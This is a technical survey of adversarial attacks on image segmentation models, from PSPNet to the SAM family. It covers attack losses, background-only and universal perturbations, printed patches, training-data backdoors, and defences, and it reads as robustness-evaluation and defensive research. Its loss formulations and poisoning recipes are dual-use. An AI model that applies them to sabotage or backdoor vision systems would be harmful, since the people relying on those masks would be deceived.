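1. The first loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the segmenter's probabilities and the correct answer. Unlike cross-entropy it has a maximum, and a pixel's pull fades to zero as p approaches zero.
2. The second is cross-entropy over the correct pixels only, which risks the drift described above but often does the most damage to pixel accuracy.
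3. The third is the same as the second, except that it divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training data.

The third loss aims at mIoU. An attack can't optimise mIoU directly, because the usual calculation pools pixels from the whole test set. But a class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the segmenter labels correctly:

TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

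TP counts the pixels of the class that the segmenter finds, FN counts those it misses, and FP counts the pixels of other classes that it wrongly assigns to the class. Lowering the right-hand side therefore forces the IoU down. If the training data contain 50 times as many sand pixels as cow pixels, the third attack weights each cow pixel 50 times as heavily as each sand pixel, which suits an attacker who wants to erase the foreground.

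All three attacks also use a perturbation budget that starts at twice the permitted size for the first 90 of 300 steps, drops to one and a half times for the next 90, and reaches the permitted size for the last 120. Croce and colleagues had noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck, and this schedule beat both longer runs and repeated restarts in nearly every comparison.

These are some of the resulting mIoUs on PASCAL VOC, with budgets on the scale from 0 to 255. UPerNet is a segmentation design, and DDC-AT (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2021) is a form of adversarial training for segmenters.

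| Segmenter | No attack | Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ordinary training | 77.2% | 0.5 | 24.0% | 18.6% | 8.6% |
| UPerNet, ordinary training | 77.2% | 1 | 8.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 76.0% | 2 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| UPerNet, adversarial training by Croce and colleagues | 75.9% | 4 | 65.6% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| The same | 75.9% | 8 | 47.3% | 41.4% | 34.6% |
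| The same | 75.9% | 12 | 26.4% | 15.8% | 5.5% |

A budget of 1 is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, and it is enough to ruin the normally trained segmenter. Results for smaller budgets show how sensitive a model is, but an attacker who can only supply an image file couldn't use those perturbations, because rounding the pixel values to whole numbers would erase them.

The choice of attack hardly matters for the last segmenter at its training budget of 4. At a budget of 12, its mIoU under CosPGD alone is almost five times as high as under SEA. Even SEA gives only an upper limit on robustness. Croce and colleagues warn that it could overestimate the robustness of a defence that works by making gradients useless, because it relies on gradients throughout and includes no black-box attack.

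### Robust segmenters tested again

DDC-AT looks much less robust when the attack runs for more steps. Gu and colleagues attacked the published PSPNet version on PASCAL VOC with plain PGD and varied the number of steps. The model's mIoU was 28.5% after 10 steps, 19.0% after 20, 14.3% after 40 and 10.5% after 100. A test that stopped at 10 steps would therefore have overstated the model's robustness, with an mIoU almost three times the 100-step figure.

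Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, suspected that more steps weren't enough. They attacked PSPNets trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with a budget of about 8. Besides PGD, they used attacks on the network's internal features. A segmenter usually consists of a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a head, which turns them into labels. One of the new attacks pushes the backbone's features towards a random direction. Another, CIRA+, does this while also raising the ordinary loss.

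The table gives mIoU. "Half" and "all" are the share of adversarial images in each training batch, and the last column gives the result under the most damaging attack for each image.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| DDC-AT, half | 71.7% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
| PGD, half | 69.0% | 25.8% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
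| PGD, all | 42.5% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| CIRA+, all | 54.9% | 18.4% | 11.0% | 9.6% |

Under PGD alone, even at 120 steps, the two models trained on half batches look like the most robust of the five. Under the full set of attacks, they are as weak as the unprotected model. Halmosi and Jelasity speculate that training on half batches made those networks disrupt the gradients PGD follows without removing the weakness, which is consistent with the success of an attack that used another route.

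Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They tested 22 adversarially trained segmenters on PASCAL VOC or Cityscapes:

- four with DDC-AT, as published
- eight trained with PGD, four of them on half batches and four on full ones
- eight trained with SegPGD, divided in the same way
- two of Croce and colleagues' UPerNets, as published

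Gu and colleagues hadn't released their trained models, so the SegPGD group consists of new models trained with their code. The group's result therefore concerns the training method more than the original networks.

Ten attacks went into the test. Four came from the SEA work, and two were new ones built on Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes. The remaining four, which included Dense Adversary Generation with two step sizes, look for a small perturbation that causes a given amount of error. Halmosi and colleagues clipped the results of those four to the budget of 8, then kept the most successful of the ten attacks for each image. These are the pixel accuracies on PASCAL VOC, without and with the attack:

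| Segmenter and training | All pixels | Foreground pixels only |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ordinary | 91.9% → 0.0% | 87.6% → 0.0% |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 91.4% → 0.0% | 87.0% → 0.0% |
| PSPNet, PGD, half | 91.2% → 0.5% | 86.7% → 0.0% |
| PSPNet, SegPGD, half | 88.2% → 0.2% | 67.3% → 0.0% |
| PSPNet, PGD, all | 79.3% → 39.3% | 40.6% → 8.2% |
| PSPNet, SegPGD, all | 79.1% → 46.2% | 38.5% → 9.1% |
| UPerNet (small), Croce and colleagues | 93.1% → 70.6% | 88.5% → 55.5% |

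The scores of every model trained on half batches fell to nearly zero on both datasets and by every measure. Combining the attacks lowered accuracy further. For the PSPNet trained with PGD on half batches, accuracy was 72.6% under the weakest of the ten attacks, 2.8% under the strongest, and 0.5% under the best attack for each image.

For a pipeline that needs a foreground mask, the right-hand column is the most relevant. Background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set, so a segmenter that returned an empty mask for every photograph would have a pixel accuracy of 74%. Even without an attack, the PSPNets trained on full batches score only five points higher and mislabel about 60% of the foreground, which makes them too inaccurate for cutting out objects, however robust they are.

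Croce and colleagues' segmenter is much better, but its protection is uneven. Halmosi and colleagues noticed this by averaging IoU in two ways. The usual way pools the pixels of a class across all test images, which gives large objects more weight. The other computes a score for each image and then averages the scores. Suppose one photograph shows a bird of 40,000 pixels and four others each show a bird of 1,000. If an attack erases the four small birds and leaves the large one intact, the pooled IoU is 40,000/44,000, or 0.91, while the average over images is 1/5, or 0.2.

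The small UPerNet showed a similar pattern. Under attack, its mIoU over pooled pixels fell from 73.5% to 32.7%, while its mIoU averaged over images, excluding background pixels, fell from 43.5% to 7.5%. Halmosi and colleagues show predicted masks in which the attacks remove small birds completely but leave part of a large one. Anyone building a system to monitor distant animals should therefore measure robustness per image and per object size, because a pooled score could look acceptable even when most of the animals are missing from the predicted masks.

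All of these tests are also somewhat unfavourable to the attacker, because the goal is to spoil the whole image. An attacker who only wants to erase the cow can leave the sand out of the loss and use the entire perturbation to change the cow's labels. A realistic test for a masking pipeline would use that narrower goal and report missed foreground and retained background.

Most of this evidence assumes white-box access. Early studies suggested that segmenters resisted perturbations made on other models. Arnab, Miksik and Torr compared many architectures in 2018 and found that perturbations often failed when the image was rescaled. Gu and colleagues point out that later work found ways to make the perturbations transfer. Keeping the model secret or adding a resizing step therefore gives little assurance of safety.

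### Defeating the localiser from the background

A segmenter's labels for the cow depend partly on the sand around it, so perturbing the sand alone can corrupt the mask. The attacker solves

max over δ of L( S(x + δ⊙(1−m)), m )

Here S is the segmenter, m is the true mask and L measures the error in the predicted mask. The factor (1−m) confines the perturbation to the background, so the cow's pixels don't change.

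Nakka and Salzmann demonstrated attacks of this kind on segmenters in 2020. They perturbed only a small region that didn't overlap the area whose labels they wanted to change. The segmenters they fooled use context from a large part of the image, which normally improves accuracy but also lets a perturbation in one place change the labels in another.

Detectors can also be fooled by changes to the background alone. Many of them begin with a region proposal network, which scores candidate rectangles for the presence of an object and adjusts their shape. To score a rectangle, the network also uses pixels outside it. In 2018, Li, Bian and Lyu added faint perturbations to small patches of background, away from the objects, and made several detectors miss real objects and report false ones.

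An attacker can also keep the detection and spoil the box. In Faster R-CNN, the network predicts a number t for the width of each box, and the final width is the candidate's width multiplied by eᵗ. If the candidate is 200 pixels wide and already fits the cow, t should be 0. An attack that pushes t to −0.5 shrinks the box to 121 pixels:

200 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 121

Suppose an attack narrows a correct box around a cow from 200 pixels to 121, and the new box has the same height and lies within the old one. The IoU of the two boxes is 121/200, or about 0.61. This counts as a correct detection at the usual threshold of 0.5, and the detector may still report "cow" with high confidence. But the crop has lost 79 pixels of width, perhaps including the head, and a test that counts only missed detections wouldn't register the attack.

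*Attack Anything* (2024), by Lian, Mei and colleagues, generalises the idea. They optimise a background pattern that is meant to work for different objects, models and tasks without altering the objects. They tested it in physical scenes as well as digital images. A reusable pattern is more troubling for a pipeline than a perturbation made for one photograph, because the attacker can prepare the surroundings before an object appears there.

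A successful attack may also leave little trace in the image that reaches the classifier. Suppose a perturbation in the sand makes the segmenter mark a wave instead of the cow. The pipeline then blanks most of the sand, and most of the perturbation with it. Anyone who later inspects the edited image will see a clean cut-out of a wave and may assume the segmenter made an ordinary error. The pipeline should store the original photograph alongside the mask, at least when the two models disagree or the mask is empty.

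Cropping to a detector's box before segmentation reduces how much background can influence the segmenter. Background can still affect the result, because the detector processes the whole photograph.

### Salient object detection

A salient object detector labels whatever stands out most in an image as foreground and everything else as background. Any wrong pixel is therefore foreground labeled as background or the reverse, so an attack on the detector directly attacks the foreground mask.

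In 2019, Li, Li and Yu described what they believed were the first successful attacks on such models, in a paper on a defence called ROSA. Perturbations worked against a wide range of existing models, which isn't surprising, since most were built on the same kind of network as other segmenters. ROSA adds its own noise to the image to break up the attacker's pattern, then trains the model to work on the noisy image.

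If a pipeline uses the prompt "cow", a second model can check whether the marked region looks like a cow. A salient object detector's output can't be checked this way because the detector has no target class.

### Printed patches

Perturbing every background pixel requires access to the digital image, but an attacker on a road can only change objects in front of the camera. Nesti and colleagues studied this case in 2022 using segmentation models for driving. They first placed patches digitally in Cityscapes images, optimising them over many random changes of size and position. They then used the CARLA driving simulator to fit a patch to one scene. Finally, they printed a patch as a billboard and filmed it outdoors.

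The patches were notably less effective in the real world than in digital images, and Nesti and colleagues question how much practical danger they pose to driving systems. A printed patch looks different as the camera moves. It also usually fills only a small part of the view, and may have little effect on how a segmenter labels pixels far from it.

The result is reassuring for a moving car, which passes a billboard in seconds. It applies less to a fixed camera, where the distance, angle and background hardly change, so an attacker can optimise a patch for exactly that view and try again if it fails. An attacker may also need to corrupt a large part of the scene to disrupt a driving system, but may only need to erase one object next to the patch to disrupt a masking pipeline.

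### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor instead of computing a perturbation. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small printed symbol, to some training images and changes their annotations to match the desired error. The trained segmenter behaves normally unless the trigger appears in an image.

Li and colleagues applied this to segmenters in 2021. Because the annotations are masks, the attacker can choose the error for each object, for example by relabelling every person as road and leaving the rest of the mask correct. They needed to poison only a small proportion of the training images. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) placed the trigger away from the objects being mislabelled. It makes the segmenter mislabel all the pixels of the chosen class, so a symbol on a fence could hide every cow in the field.

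Cityscapes has 2,975 training images, so poisoning 5% of them would mean altering 149 images. Someone who checked a random sample of 50 annotations would probably find one or two, but only if the relabelled objects were conspicuous.

Accuracy on clean test images does not reveal the backdoor, since none of them contains the trigger. An attack with PGD or SEA may also miss the trigger, because these methods search only small changes to the image and the trigger can be plainly visible. The practical protection is control over the training data. A builder who fine-tunes a segmenter on masks from an outside annotation service should compare a sample of those masks with the photographs, looking especially for objects of the target class that have no mask.

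## Attacks on promptable segmentation models

An attacker can defeat a fixed-class segmenter by changing the labels it gives to a cow's pixels. The SAM models return a mask without a class label, so the attacker has to erase, damage or move the mask. The mask also depends on the prompt, so a perturbation that defeats a click on the cow's flank may fail against a click on its head.

How much this protects a pipeline depends on where the prompt comes from. If a person clicks on each photograph, the attacker has to guess the click. An automated pipeline may send the word "cow" with every photograph, which is much easier to guess. Newer attacks work without knowledge of the prompt, and some don't need the photograph in advance.

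### A known click

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, erased masks by pushing SAM's pixel scores, which are positive for foreground, down to about −10, a typical value for ordinary background. If s(p, x) stands for the scores that SAM computes for prompt p and image x, their attack solves

min over δ of ‖max(s(p, x+δ), −10) + 10‖²

A pixel with a score of 6 adds 16² = 256 to this loss, and a pixel with a score of −4 adds 36. A pixel at −15 adds nothing, because the maximum replaces its score with −10. Without the maximum, it would add 25, and the attack would waste part of its budget on raising a background pixel towards −10.

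Ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8 (on a 0–255 scale) reduced the mIoU to 4.9%. Without the maximum, the same attack reduced it to 16.4%. Both figures measure the overlap between SAM's masks for the attacked and clean images, so an unperturbed image would score 100%.

The attack is much weaker if the attacker guesses the wrong click. When Zhang and colleagues made a perturbation for one click and tested it on another, the mIoU was 42.3%. Optimising the perturbation for 100 clicks at once reduced the mIoU to 12.5%, and using 400 clicks reduced it to 9.7%.

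Attackers could also make SAM return a mask of their choice in most cases, such as a hand-designed shape or the mask of another object in the photograph. This is more dangerous for a pipeline than an empty mask, which the code can detect and send to a person. If the pipeline requests a cow and gets a neat mask of a parasol, nothing in the output reveals the error, because SAM doesn't label its masks.

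### Any click on the object

Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, assume that the attacker wants to hide one object and doesn't know where on it the user will click. They draw a rectangle over the object, place a regular grid of points P inside it, and average the Attack-SAM loss L over those points:

min over δ of (1/|P|) · Σ(p in P) L(x+δ, p)

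The attack was tested on 200 photographs, with a random click inside a rectangle a third as wide and a third as high as the image. At a budget of only 2, the mIoU was 3.0%, compared with 20.6% for an Attack-SAM perturbation aimed at the centre of the rectangle. In an example photograph, SAM can no longer separate a corgi from its surroundings, but its segmentation of objects outside the rectangle is unaffected. Checking whether SAM still works elsewhere in the image therefore wouldn't reveal such an attack.

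The basic version transfers poorly to other models. A perturbation made on the smallest SAM left an mIoU of 40.8% on the largest one at a budget of 8. Shen and colleagues therefore added a step that randomly strengthens and weakens the image's frequency components, from coarse shapes to fine textures, during the attack. This keeps the perturbation from depending too closely on the details one model is sensitive to. With this step, the mIoU on the largest SAM fell to 9.3%, although the attacker had no access to that model's parameters.

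Among other variants at the same budget, the smallest version of HQ-SAM kept 2.6%, while MobileSAM and the larger FastSAM kept 57.0% and 55.4%. Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few hand-picked images to Meta's online SAM service. The attack worked for some clicks, but the service was more robust than the local models, perhaps because it preprocesses the images. With so few images, the test shows only that hidden preprocessing doesn't stop every attack.

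### Features shared by every prompt

SAM encodes the image before the prompt enters the model. If an attacker corrupts the encoder's features, the model uses those corrupted features for every click, box or phrase. Croce and Hein attacked the encoder alone in 2024, which Zhou and colleagues describe as removing the dependence on specific prompts.

A simple attack of this kind perturbs an image to push its features as far as possible from the original ones. Lu, Yang and Wang, in *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, found that such perturbations hardly changed the features extracted by a second model, even one with a similar design and training data. Perturbations that moved the features towards those of another natural image affected both models similarly. Lu and colleagues suggest that a shift in an arbitrary direction is just noise to the second model, whereas both models recognise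 the features of a real scene.

Their attack, UAD, first creates a suitable target by warping the photograph. It shifts patches of the image so that the shapes change but the textures still look natural, and it favours warps whose features a small perturbation can approach. It then perturbs the original photograph x to resemble the warped version x̂ in the encoder E:

min over δ of cos(E(x+δ), E(x)) − cos(E(x+δ), E(x̂))

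Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. A person still sees the original photograph, but SAM tends to outline shapes from the warped one.

With a budget of 8, the mIoU was 51.5% on the SAM model used to make the perturbation and 69.0% on the largest SAM. An Attack-SAM perturbation optimised for many clicks left the mIoU at 68.1% and 78.7% respectively. Both attacks appear much weaker than those on a known click, but their task was also far harder. Lu and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs with 98,875 masks, so each perturbation had to spoil about 99 masks under several random points and boxes. A pipeline meant to find a cow uses only one of those masks, and an attacker can devote the whole budget to it.

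### Perturbations that protect a photograph

Lu and colleagues present UAD as a way to protect people who own or appear in photographs. Promptable segmenters make it easy to cut a person or an artwork out of an image and paste it into a forged scene. An owner could add the perturbation before publishing a photograph, so that a forger's segmenter returns a useless mask.

The protection is far from complete. On the largest SAM, only 10.2% of the masks fell below an IoU of 10%, so a forger could still extract at least part of most objects. Protection is also harder than attack, because the forger needs only one successful cut-out. The owner can choose the perturbation only once, while the forger can wait for a newer segmenter, try several or trace the outline by hand.

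If photographers start adding protective perturbations to images on the web, a pipeline that processes those images may produce bad masks, even though its builders have no interest in forgery and nobody meant to attack it. Failures concentrated in photographs from one website would be a reason to look for such perturbations.

### Universal perturbations and SAM 2

All the attacks above compute a new perturbation for each photograph. Han and colleagues introduced universal perturbations for SAM in 2023, which apply the same pattern to every image, and DarkSAM followed in 2024. DarkSAM changes both the pixels and the frequency components of an image so that SAM treats objects as background, and it optimises its pattern over many images and prompts.

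Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, report that DarkSAM at a budget of 10 cut SAM's average mIoU by 98.25% relative to its clean score. The same attack cut SAM 2's average mIoU by only 22.26%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the difference to SAM 2's memory and its reuse of the first frame's prompt. When they perturbed a single frame in the middle of a video, SAM 2 kept following the object because it remembered the clean frames. Perturbing the earlier frames damaged the mask on the current one. They also computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame and added it to all the others, but this had little effect even at a budget of 32.

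DarkSAM was also weak on single images, where SAM 2 has no earlier frames to use, so memory can't fully explain SAM 2's robustness. With the attack adapted to the smallest SAM 2, the mIoU on images from three video collections stayed between 53% and 64%, compared with SAM 2's average of above 76% without an attack. Zhou and colleagues suggest that SAM 2's newer architecture and more varied training data also make it more robust.

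Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each, so that the perturbation doesn't rely on a particular click. One part of the loss turns foreground into background, and another pushes the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame. The part aimed at video reduces the similarity between consecutive attacked frames:

min over δ of cos(E(xᵢ₊₁+δ), E(xᵢ+δ))

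Neighbouring frames normally have almost the same features, so the memory of one frame is a good guide to the next. If the perturbation makes the features change sharply from frame to frame, the memory becomes misleading, and errors accumulate with each bad frame.

With point prompts, UAP-SAM2 reduced the average mIoU on video to 37.7%, compared with 58.8% for the adapted DarkSAM. Its largest lead over the next-best attack, 22.5 points, was on single images from the YouTube collection, so its advantage doesn't come only from disrupting the sequence. On single images from DAVIS, another video collection, the lead was 0.1 points.

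### AdvPCS and phrase prompts

Before SAM 3, people used phrase prompts with SAM by connecting it to a text-driven detector. Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model* that white-box attacks defeated such a system. In SAM 3 the detector is part of the model, so an attacker can optimise against the whole path from phrase to mask.

AdvPCS, a universal attack by Zhou and colleagues (2026), targets SAM 3's presence score, the model's estimate of whether the requested object is in the image. SAM 3 multiplies every candidate's match score by this estimate, so lowering it to 0.01 removes every mask, however well the mask fits the object.

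Training the perturbation works as follows:

1. **Find the hardest prompts.** A language model rewrites the phrase in several ways, and the code keeps the version for which SAM 3 is most confident that the object is present. It also tries points on the left, centre and right of the object, and boxes of the normal size and 15% or 30% larger.
2. **Suppress the scores.** The attack lowers the presence score and the match scores under all three kinds of prompt together.
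3. **Keep the prompts in step.** An extra term penalises differences between the match probabilities under a phrase, a point and a box, so that the perturbation doesn't specialise in the easiest kind.
4. **Disturb the memory.** From the second frame on, the attack makes SAM 3's memory change differently from how it would change on the clean video.

The first step turns the optimisation into a contest between the perturbation and the prompt. If C(x+δ, p) is SAM 3's confidence that the object is present, a simplified form is

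min over δ of max over p of C(x+δ, p)

A perturbation that lowers the confidence for the most resistant wording should also work for easier ones.

The scores in the second step are logits, which can take any value and which SAM 3 converts into probabilities. Write r for the presence logit and z for the match logit. For each kind of prompt, the loss contains

(r − τ)² + λ(z − τ)², with τ = log(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6

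The target τ corresponds to a probability of 1%. The weight λ is 5 for boxes and 1 for points and phrases, because boxes were the hardest to defeat.

For the memory, Zhou and colleagues compare changes from one frame to the next. Let Δo be the change in the object pointer and Δm the change in the stored features. The attack minimises

cos(Δo_attacked, Δo_clean) + cos(Δm_attacked, Δm_clean)

Each term is 1 if the memory changes in the same direction as on the clean video and −1 if it changes in the opposite direction. UAP-SAM2 makes attacked frames differ from one another, while AdvPCS makes the memory change differently than it would without the attack.

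They trained the perturbation on 100 videos from SA-CO, the dataset released with SAM 3, using 15 frames from each and a budget of 10. The table gives SAM 3's mIoU before and after the attack:

| Prompt and dataset | Video | Single images |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase, SA-CO | 68.48% → 0.00% | 87.54% → 0.07% |
| Point, YouTube | 85.29% → 6.29% | 74.17% → 0.09% |
| Point, MOSE | 69.12% → 8.17% | 78.90% → 0.84% |
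| Point, DAVIS | 69.73% → 7.89% | 68.21% → 0.32% |
| Box, YouTube | 88.28% → 39.62% | 88.19% → 4.18% |
| Box, MOSE | 75.15% → 25.20% | 86.54% → 7.95% |
| Box, DAVIS | 88.14% → 41.13% | 87.98% → 3.95% |
| Average | 77.74% → 18.33% | 81.65% → 2.49% |

The result for phrases is as bad as it could be, but it comes from the same dataset as the training videos, and Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the test videos were separate. Their text gives 17.48% on YouTube and 25.90% on DAVIS as phrase-prompt results, but their table lists these figures as averages for point prompts across three models. The table contains no phrase results outside SA-CO, so AdvPCS alone can't show how well a phrase attack carries over to other kinds of photographs.

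### Evidence from a second attack

Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) provide that evidence in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*. Their UCD attack also trains one perturbation for all images and phrases. The perturbation lowers the final concept scores, shrinks the masks, moves any that remain away from their clean positions, and changes the encoder's features. They trained it on 100 images with a perturbation budget of 8 and tested it on separate images from five datasets.

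SAM 3's average precision for masks fell from 59.4 to 18.7 across the five datasets. On OpenImages, which was not used in training, it fell from 75.9 to 21.2. Phrase attacks therefore generalise to new images and datasets, although SAM 3 scored higher here than the 0.00% mIoU in the AdvPCS study. The two scores aren't directly comparable because average precision also depends on how the detections are ranked.

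Every candidate depends on the presence score, but when Wang and colleagues targeted only that score in the UCD study, average precision hardly changed, at 57.3. Targeting only the match scores lowered it to 37.5, and targeting the product of the two lowered it to 18.7. A builder who knows that a cow is present can set the presence probability to 1, but that is unlikely to be a good defence, because UCD and AdvPCS also attack the match scores. Neither study tested this defence.

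UCD had little effect at a perturbation budget of 4, where average precision was 56.7, close to the clean score. At a budget of 16, average precision fell to 5.8. But a budget of 4 can be enough to attack SAM 3. Zhou and colleagues report that AdvPCS significantly reduced mIoU at that budget under every kind of prompt.

Differences in training effort may explain some of this. UCD trains its perturbation for two steps on each of 100 images, while AdvPCS goes through its 1,500 frames 15 times. The two studies also got very different results with UAP-SAM2, which both adapted to SAM 3. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it looked almost harmless, leaving an average precision of 56.8. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it reduced the mIoU for phrases on SA-CO video to 1.18%. The budgets and metrics differ too, but a builder who tries an old attack for a few minutes and finds no damage learns very little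 about the model's robustness.

### Why boxes are harder to defeat

A phrase names the object but doesn't give its location, so the model has to find it. If the attack hides the features that identify a cow, the model can't find the cow. A box gives the cow's location and approximate size, and perturbing the photograph can't change those coordinates once the segmenter has received them. The model still has to separate the cow from the sand inside the box, but it doesn't have to search the whole image.

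A point provides less information than a box, since a click on the flank doesn't show where the cow ends. Adding points helps, though. With AdvPCS on video, SAM 3's average mIoU rose from 7.5% with one point to 20.6% with four, and was 19.7% with five. This fits the idea that location makes a prompt harder to defeat, but the gain is small compared with the clean score of 83%.

Boxes gave SAM 3 little protection on single images, where its mIoU fell to between 4% and 8%, compared with 25% to 41% on video. This is possibly because the tracker's memory carries the location forward from the first frame, so a good start helps with later frames. But Zhou and colleagues optimised separately for images and video, so memory may not be the only cause. Results with boxes on single images also varied by model: EfficientSAM3, a smaller variant, kept 53% to 59%, while SAM 3.1 kept 13% to 19%. Builders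 who process photographs one at a time can't count on the resistance that SAM 3 showed on video.

When the mask fails, the pipeline can still crop to a trustworthy box. In Borji's COCO sample, the object filled 58.1% of its box on average. Treating the whole box as the mask of such an object gives an IoU of 0.58, which is better than SAM 3 achieved under AdvPCS in any of the box tests. However, the crop includes the background in the corners and any perturbation there.

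This works only if the box is correct. If a detector draws the box from the same perturbed photograph, the attacker can attack the detector. Boxes can also be wrong without an attacker, and *BREPS* showed that small shifts in a box can be enough to ruin a mask. The box is most reliable when it comes from something the attacker can't influence, such as a fixed region on a conveyor belt or a separate depth sensor.

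### Defences and partial attacks on video

Zhou and colleagues tried two defences against AdvPCS. The first corrupts the image by adding splashes or changing the colour saturation, to try to disturb the perturbation. Stronger corruption lowered the clean mIoU from about 70% to 40%, while the mIoU under attack stayed below 15%. The second removes some of the model's parameters. Removing 60% lowered the clean mIoU from about 70% to under 5%, and the mIoU under attack stayed near zero. These tests rule out two crude defences but give little evidence about defences designed for SAM 3.

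Wang and colleagues tried more relevant ones. In one, SAM 3 receives four versions of the phrase, such as "a photo of a cow", and the code combines the results. In another, they froze the encoders and retrained the layers that detect and score objects on a mixture of clean and attacked images. They then trained a new UCD perturbation against the retrained model. These are the average precisions for masks:

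| Defence | No attack | Original UCD | Retrained UCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 18.7 | Not applicable |
| Four versions of the phrase | 16.6 | 2.0 | Not reported |
| Retrained detection layers | 60.6 | 20.8 | 32.3 |

The four phrases ruined performance on clean images. Retraining preserved clean-image performance but gained only two points against the original attack. The new perturbation did less damage than the old one, but this doesn't make the model any safer, because an attacker would keep using the old one. The experiment left the encoder unchanged, and every prompt shares the encoder's features. Neither study tested a model with a hardened encoder or adapted a method such as *Robust SAM* to SAM 3.

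If an attacker can't perturb every frame of a video, the clean frames are partly protected. SAM 3's memory carries damage into them, but far less than perturbing every frame would cause. Wang and colleagues perturbed only the beginning of 15-frame clips and measured SAM 3 on the remaining frames. Perturbing one frame lowered average precision on the rest by 4.0 points, and perturbing 14 lowered it by 10.4 points on the final frame.

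They also tested a filter that accepts an object only if its score and mask remain stable over several frames. With one perturbed frame, the filter reduced the loss in average precision from 4.0 points to 2.5, but it lowered average precision on clean clips from 47.5 to 31.4, below the 43.5 that the unfiltered system scored under attack.

### What the attacker needs

AdvPCS and UCD both assume white-box access during training, which SAM 3's public weights provide. An attacker may not need access to the exact version. A UCD perturbation trained on SAM 3 lowered the average precision of SAM 3.1 from 45.8 to 13.7 without any adjustment, so upgrading to SAM 3.1 is no defence. Fine-tuning a private copy isn't reliable protection either, because attacks on SAM can also work on models built on it.

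Models are harder to attack when the attacker can only query them. Jankowski and colleagues found that the phrase-driven version of SAM resisted the black-box attacks they tried, including one that made many small random changes and kept those that helped. This finding is relevant to pipelines with an unpublished segmenter, but such resistance does not protect pipelines built on public weights.

Backdoors planted through training data also work on SAM. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes three attacks, and the least successful, which erased the mask, worked in 90.8% of cases.

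The universal perturbations for SAM 3 are digital and cover the whole image. An attacker can add one to a file before uploading it, or to a camera's output if they have broken into the system. Printing one on a sign would leave most of the camera's view unchanged, and neither study tested this. The results are therefore a serious concern for services that accept uploaded photographs, but weaker evidence about attackers who can only place objects in front of a camera.

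Both studies also resized the images to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels. In a deployed system, an attacker usually has to add the perturbation to a photograph of a different size, which the pipeline then shrinks and perhaps compresses. An attacker who knows about these steps can include them in the optimisation, so they aren't a defence, but a realistic test should apply them in the same order as the pipeline.

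For a masking pipeline, the most important missing test is a perturbation confined to the background. AdvPCS and UCD change the cow's pixels as well as the sand, so some of the changes would reach the classifier even with a perfect mask. Running a UCD-style attack on the sand alone, and recording how often SAM 3 misses the cow or marks something else, would show whether the segmenter adds a new weakness.

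## Making segmentation harder to attack

A developer can harden a segmenter the same way as a classifier, by training it to return the correct mask on attacked images. This is harder to get right with segmenters, and early attempts produced models with almost no robustness.

### Adversarial training

Each attack step in adversarial training needs another pass through the network, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. Some developers attack only half of the images in each batch, which keeps accuracy on clean images high. Under strong attacks, models trained this way were as weak as unprotected ones, and Halmosi and Jelasity concluded that a segmenter gains robustness only if the developer attacks every training image.

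In Halmosi and Jelasity's own models, training only on images attacked with three steps of CIRA+ lowered clean mIoU by about 20 points, and mIoU under the most damaging attacks was 9.6%. With two steps, clean mIoU was slightly higher, at 57.5%, but mIoU under those attacks was only 5.2%. Masks this inaccurate are of little use to a classifier. The researchers had the resources to train only a handful of models, all PSPNets on Cityscapes, so the loss may be larger or smaller with other designs.

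Croce and colleagues got much better results by changing the starting point. A segmenter's backbone usually begins as an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which a perturbation of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale can fool. They started from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, added a decoder with random weights, and trained the whole segmenter on attacked images with perturbations of up to 4. These are the mIoUs on PASCAL VOC for a UPerNet under their SEA attacks. The cost column applies the k + 1 rule and counts 50 epochs of ordinary training as 1.

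| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | No attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 77.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 75.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 76.3% | 59.6% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 73.1% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 75.5% | 64.8% | 35.1% |

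Two attack steps and 50 epochs of training gave no robustness with an ordinary backbone, so training on attacked images isn't enough by itself. The same training with a robust backbone reached 60.8%, slightly more than the ordinary backbone reached after training six times as long. The cost column leaves out the training of the robust classifier, but a builder can download one.

The loss in clean accuracy is small here. Ordinary training gave 77.2%, and the robust model trained with five attack steps gave 75.2% (another table in the same paper gives 75.9%). The same design did worse on ADE20K, which has 150 classes, scoring 31.7% on clean images and 17.2% under attack at a budget of 4. A version trained with two steps from an ordinary backbone scored 36.4% on clean images but was not robust.

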